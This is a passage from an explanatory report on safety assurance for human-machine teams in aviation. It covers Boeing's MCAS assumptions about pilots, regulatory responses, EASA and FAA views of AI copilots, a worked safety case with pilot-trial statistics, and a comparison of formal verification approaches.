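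Neogi and colleagues point out that the rules and standards implicitly treat the aircraft as the tool of a pilot who is responsible for operating it safely. They expect that, with new kinds of teaming, hazard assessments will include more crew responses that nobody can justify from long experience, so the evidence will have to come from new studies.

### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when an expected response is wrong. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. One faulty sensor could trigger it. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again after five seconds.

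The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing classed unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it with ordinary use of the controls, would immediately re-trim to relieve the force on the control column, and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing told the NTSB that it used them for all its models.

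Boeing had also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but the simulator reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, without the sensor fault that might cause it. In the accidents, the same false reading also set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column.

Three crews met this combination, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the crew cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and cut it off again for the rest of the flight. The next day's crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes and never used the cutoff. The Ethiopian crew apparently used it, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was back on half a minute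 before impact, and MCAS then acted again.

### Seven years of work on crew assumptions

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce, and that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

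In 2020, Congress passed a requirement, now in the U.S. Code, that will apply only once the FAA has issued the related regulations. An applicant for a new or amended certificate for a transport aeroplane will then have to show that its assumptions about pilot response times are realistic, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. A committee also recommended that manufacturers give airlines the assumptions in their safety assessments and use the airlines' feedback to check them. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate the existing regulation, policy and standards.

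Much of the detailed work has gone to industry groups. GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft manufacturers, reviewed the recommendations and made crew assumptions and response times two of its twelve topics. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) is addressed to four regulators. According to Neogi and colleagues, regulators also asked two SAE committees to bring human factors into the safety assessment process, and a subcommittee began with functional hazard assessments. The matching European document was due on 30 June 2026, but the responsible standards group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2*, still lists it as a draft.

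EASA has been blunter, writing in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal that most applicants "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that their assumptions are valid. It proposed a documented method for cases where the crew's expected response makes a failure count as less severe. It has also issued *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003*, which gives manufacturers guidance on analysing in-service events that involve human interventions. One aim, according to the EASA proposal, was to find crew behaviours that "deviate from the assumptions" made at certification. This is much like the runtime monitoring of human models described earlier, but it covers an airline fleet instead of a single robot.

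None of this provides the numbers that a contract for a pilot needs. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, conclude that no valid method can reliably predict how pilots will behave in actual operations. The response times they found vary widely:

| Situation in the simulator | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| Alert that requires immediate action (one aircraft type, early 1980s) | 8 to 11 seconds |
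| Command from a collision-avoidance system | 1 to 7 seconds |
| The same kind of command after a 40-second advance warning, from a later prototype | Less than 2 seconds |
| Automation unexpectedly levels the aircraft off | 18 seconds on average, for the 7 pilots out of 16 who understood what was happening |

The copilot in the sensor scenario waits five seconds for an answer before it can switch sensors by itself. The estimate in the first row allows two to three seconds to notice the alert and five to six to decide what to do, so a competent pilot might still be deciding at five seconds. A contract that required an answer by then could be false for many good pilots. The estimate is old and comes from a single aircraft, but Cardosi and colleagues warn that simulator results are the "best case", so real responses may be slower.

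### A teammate in Europe and a tool in America

EASA and the FAA are both working out how to approve AI in aircraft, and they describe its relation to the pilot differently.

A status paper by EASA (2026) defines four levels of AI. At Level 1, AI assists people. At Level 2, the two cooperate or collaborate, and the AI makes some decisions or takes some actions under human oversight. An automated copilot that can switch sensors on its own would probably be at Level 2. At Level 3, the AI works with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA published guidance on Level 2 and human-AI teaming in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a further issue of the guidance that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

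Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's status paper of September 2026 lists the first proposal but not the second. The paper suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". An assessor should ask the same about a pilot's contract.

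In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA wants engineers to treat AI as a tool and writes that AI "cannot be a copilot" or part of crew resource management. Collins Aerospace's NASA-funded project called its program a copilot and derived the program's duties from crew resource management.

A contract means the same whatever its owner is called, so the mathematics doesn't change. The FAA is concerned about responsibility. A machine can't be accountable for anything, so the designer must answer for what it does, and a pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may misjudge how it fails. In a team proof, the designer therefore answers for each of the machine's guarantees, but it remains unclear who answers for the pilot's guarantees when the designer chose them and the pilot never agreed to them.

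The FAA also distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. A copilot that adapts its warnings to each pilot during flight would be learning AI. The FAA treats assurance of learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations. Even for learned AI, it considers the existing software guidance inadequate, because nobody can trace a neural network's weights back to requirements. It suggests that new methods may include criteria for choosing formal methods. The copilot's hand-written rules largely avoid the tracing problem, which is a good reason to confine learning to a small part of such a system.

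SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) indicates that it covers the use of formal methods and the connection with ARP4761A. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a date of 31 December 2026 and lists both the standard and a companion report on human factors as drafts. A document on reinforcement learning is due six months later. For now, an applicant with a proof about a pilot and a learning copilot would have to negotiate with the regulator over how much the proof counts. The FAA already handles AI projects case by case.

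### A safety argument for the sensor

A safety case divides a claim about the system into smaller claims that together imply it, each with its own evidence. Chance and colleagues mention UL 4600, a standard that guides developers through such a case for fully automated vehicles. The example below arranges the Collins Aerospace results in the same way, although the project did not. Its main claim is that the team does not keep using an unreliable sensor when a reliable one is available.

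| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are complete. | Hazard analysis, expert review, a check that some system could meet them all | Nobody has a full list of hazards to compare them with. |
| The team is safe if the pilot and the copilot both keep their contracts. | The proof in AGREE | It covers only the modelled sensors and messages. |
| The copilot's rules keep its contract. | Model checking in nuXmv | The properties checked match the contract only in intent. |
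| The software on board does what the model of the rules does. | Tests, simulation, review of the translator | A separate program, outside the model, compares the sensors. |
| The pilot behaves as assumed. | Simulator trials, records from service | Hardly any such evidence exists yet. |

Writing the argument out exposes a gap between the theorem and the main claim. The theorem allows the team to keep using an unreliable sensor if the pilot disagrees with the warning, but the main claim has no such exception. Closing the gap requires either weakening the main claim or adding a sub-claim that pilots reject only false warnings. The sub-claim would need separate trials, because pilots who answer promptly don't necessarily answer correctly.

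The sub-claims also show how much a proof can add. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the first four and 50% confident in the fifth, and treats the doubts as independent. Confidence in the whole argument is then

0.95⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 41%

If a flawless proof made the second sub-claim certain, the total would rise to 43%. If trials raised confidence in the pilot to 95%, it would rise to 77%. These figures are invented, and real assessors rarely put numbers on their confidence. But a proof can't remove more doubt than there was about the sub-claim it proves, and in this argument most of the doubt is about the pilot.

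The proof also shows what the trials need to test, a benefit the calculation leaves out. The earlier hand proof relies on the pilot answering every alert but not on the pilot staying silent otherwise, so an experimenter can concentrate on whether pilots answer.

### What it costs to trust the pilot

Suppose the safety case needs 95% confidence that pilots answer at least 99% of alerts. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that takes about 300 trials without a failure. The exact number is 299, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. One failure raises the total to 473 trials, and two raise it to 628. Pilots who meet the requirement may well fail the test. If they answer 99.5% of alerts, the chance of 299 successes in a row is 22%.

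According to Cardosi and colleagues, the pilot tests that the FAA uses to set training and rating requirements usually involve two or three crews besides the FAA's own pilots. Those tests have a different purpose, and experts interpret the results. But if three crews all answered an alert, that alone would show, with 95% confidence, only that crews answer it at least 37% of the time.

Each trial needs a new pilot, because a pilot who has seen the alert once will be expecting it. At two hours per session, 299 trials would take about 600 hours in the simulator and would cover only one alert, in one cockpit, under one workload.

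Whether 99% is good enough depends on the hazard. If the active sensor becomes unreliable once in 1,000 flight hours and the pilot misses one alert in a hundred, the team keeps using a bad sensor about once in 100,000 hours. That is roughly the limit for a "major" failure. If the failure were catastrophic, the pilot could miss no more than one alert in a million, and supporting that figure would take about three million trials without a miss, which no applicant could run. For the worst hazards, the design therefore has to stay safe when the pilot does nothing, for example by switching sensors automatically. Engineers would then have to show that the copilot can tell which sensor is wrong, but they can test that millions of times without a pilot.

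### The approaches compared

The table compares the approaches by what they could contribute to a case like this one.

| Approach | Statement proved | Assumption about the human | Hazard addressed | Evidence still needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis (STPA and its extensions) | None; it produces requirements | The analyst has listed the relevant actions | Unsafe interactions without a broken part | That no important scenario is missing | Published handbook; the team version is recent |
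| Interface and mental-model checks | The operator can always know the mode or the available commands | Holds the right mental model and notices every signal | Mode confusion | That training and displays achieve this | Case studies on pumps and parts of autopilots |
| Task models with errors | No harm with at most *k* errors of the listed kinds | Otherwise follows the procedure | Slips, omissions, unsafe procedures | That real errors fit the list and the limit | Working tools and several case studies |
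| Cognitive models | No harm for the modelled mind | The modeller's rules and numbers are right | Forgetting, misplaced attention | Comparison with real operators | Small examples |
| Logics of knowledge | The displays reveal the danger | Reasons perfectly | Hidden states of the machine | That people draw the conclusion in time | A few accident analyses |
| Contracts | The team is safe if each member keeps its contract | Keeps the contract, such as answering alerts | Failures of coordination | Pilot trials; a match between model and code | Industrial prototype in a simulator |
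| Probabilistic models | The chance of failure is below a limit | Error rates and their dependence are right | Rare combinations of events | Measured rates | Strong tools, mostly scripted people |
| Synthesis | The controller avoids harm whatever the permitted moves | Stays within the permitted moves | Wrong decisions by the machine | That sensors, brakes and limits on the human hold | Mostly simulations |

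The table omits simulation and trials with people because they don't produce formal proofs, but most of the entries in the "evidence still needed" column depend on them. Synthesis comes closest to needing no evidence about people, but only when the machine has enough authority to keep everyone safe on its own. None of the studies behind the table describes a regulator accepting a formal proof as evidence about a crew.

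### Is the proof worth having?

Sceptics worry first about false confidence. In the Collins Aerospace project, a wrongly declared variable made false properties provable. The researchers noticed, but a regulator who saw only a list of proved properties would have seen no sign of the error.

Worse, a valid proof could make a hazard classification look better supported than it is. An analyst who had modelled MCAS with Boeing's four assumptions as the pilot's contract could probably have proved that unwanted activation never led to a crash, and this would have appeared to support the "major" classification.

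A proof makes its assumptions explicit, as defenders of formal methods often point out, but Boeing's assumptions were already explicit enough for investigators to list them. Boeing's assessment lacked a realistic test. A model of the whole aircraft might have helped, because an analyst could put a fault into the sensor and see everything that follows from it, including the stall warning, the disagreeing readings and the nose-down trim. The designers of the simulator trial would then have had a list of effects to reproduce. This benefit comes from modelling the fault and its consequences together, and doesn't require a proof.

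CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a research summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, makes the broader criticism that no current method links the properties people want from a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine teams. It adds that current assurance methods, such as the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, don't meet this challenge. The claim that no method makes this link is too strong, because the contracts for the pilot and copilot did make one. But those contracts covered only three sensors and a handful of messages, and they left a small gap between the two halves of the proof, so the criticism still looks fair for a whole mission.

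Luckcuck (2021) argues in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that formal methods can be useful from the first requirements through to operation, and that they require about as much skill as good tests or simulations. Luckcuck also acknowledges a "reality gap" between the models engineers use at design time and the world. In a survey of industrial projects that Luckcuck cites, the most common formal technique was writing the requirements formally. This fits the evidence from the dressing robot, where turning English into formulas exposed vague and conflicting requirements. A company could get much of the benefit of formal methods from this step alone.

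The best evidence for the defenders is that the copilot project found nine errors, including a program that ignored the pilot's answer, before any aircraft flew with the copilot. Neogi and colleagues add that a shared model let specialists catch conflicting assumptions and try out different divisions of work between pilot and machine. But the researchers used simulation as well as proofs, and nobody tried simulation alone on the same design. Luckcuck describes a study of a robot in which even a crude simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs that had appeared in field tests. Reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one, so neither result settles how much proofs add. A useful experiment would give two groups of engineers the same design and budget, let only one group use formal methods, and have independent assessors judge the two safety cases.

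A proof can also fail to help because the regulator doesn't know how to interpret it. Luckcuck and Farrell write that formal methods are "not a silver bullet", and that specialists will need to work with regulators to get the results accepted. Aviation is further along because it already has DO-333. In the UK nuclear industry, researchers and the regulator had only begun to discuss the issue in 2021, with a joint paper.

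The objection about cost is getting weaker, at least for the proofs, because AI agents can now write them. A team that once had to choose a few properties to prove could soon prove hundreds. But each new property that relies on the pilot adds something to test in the simulator, and testing 299 pilots will take as long as before.
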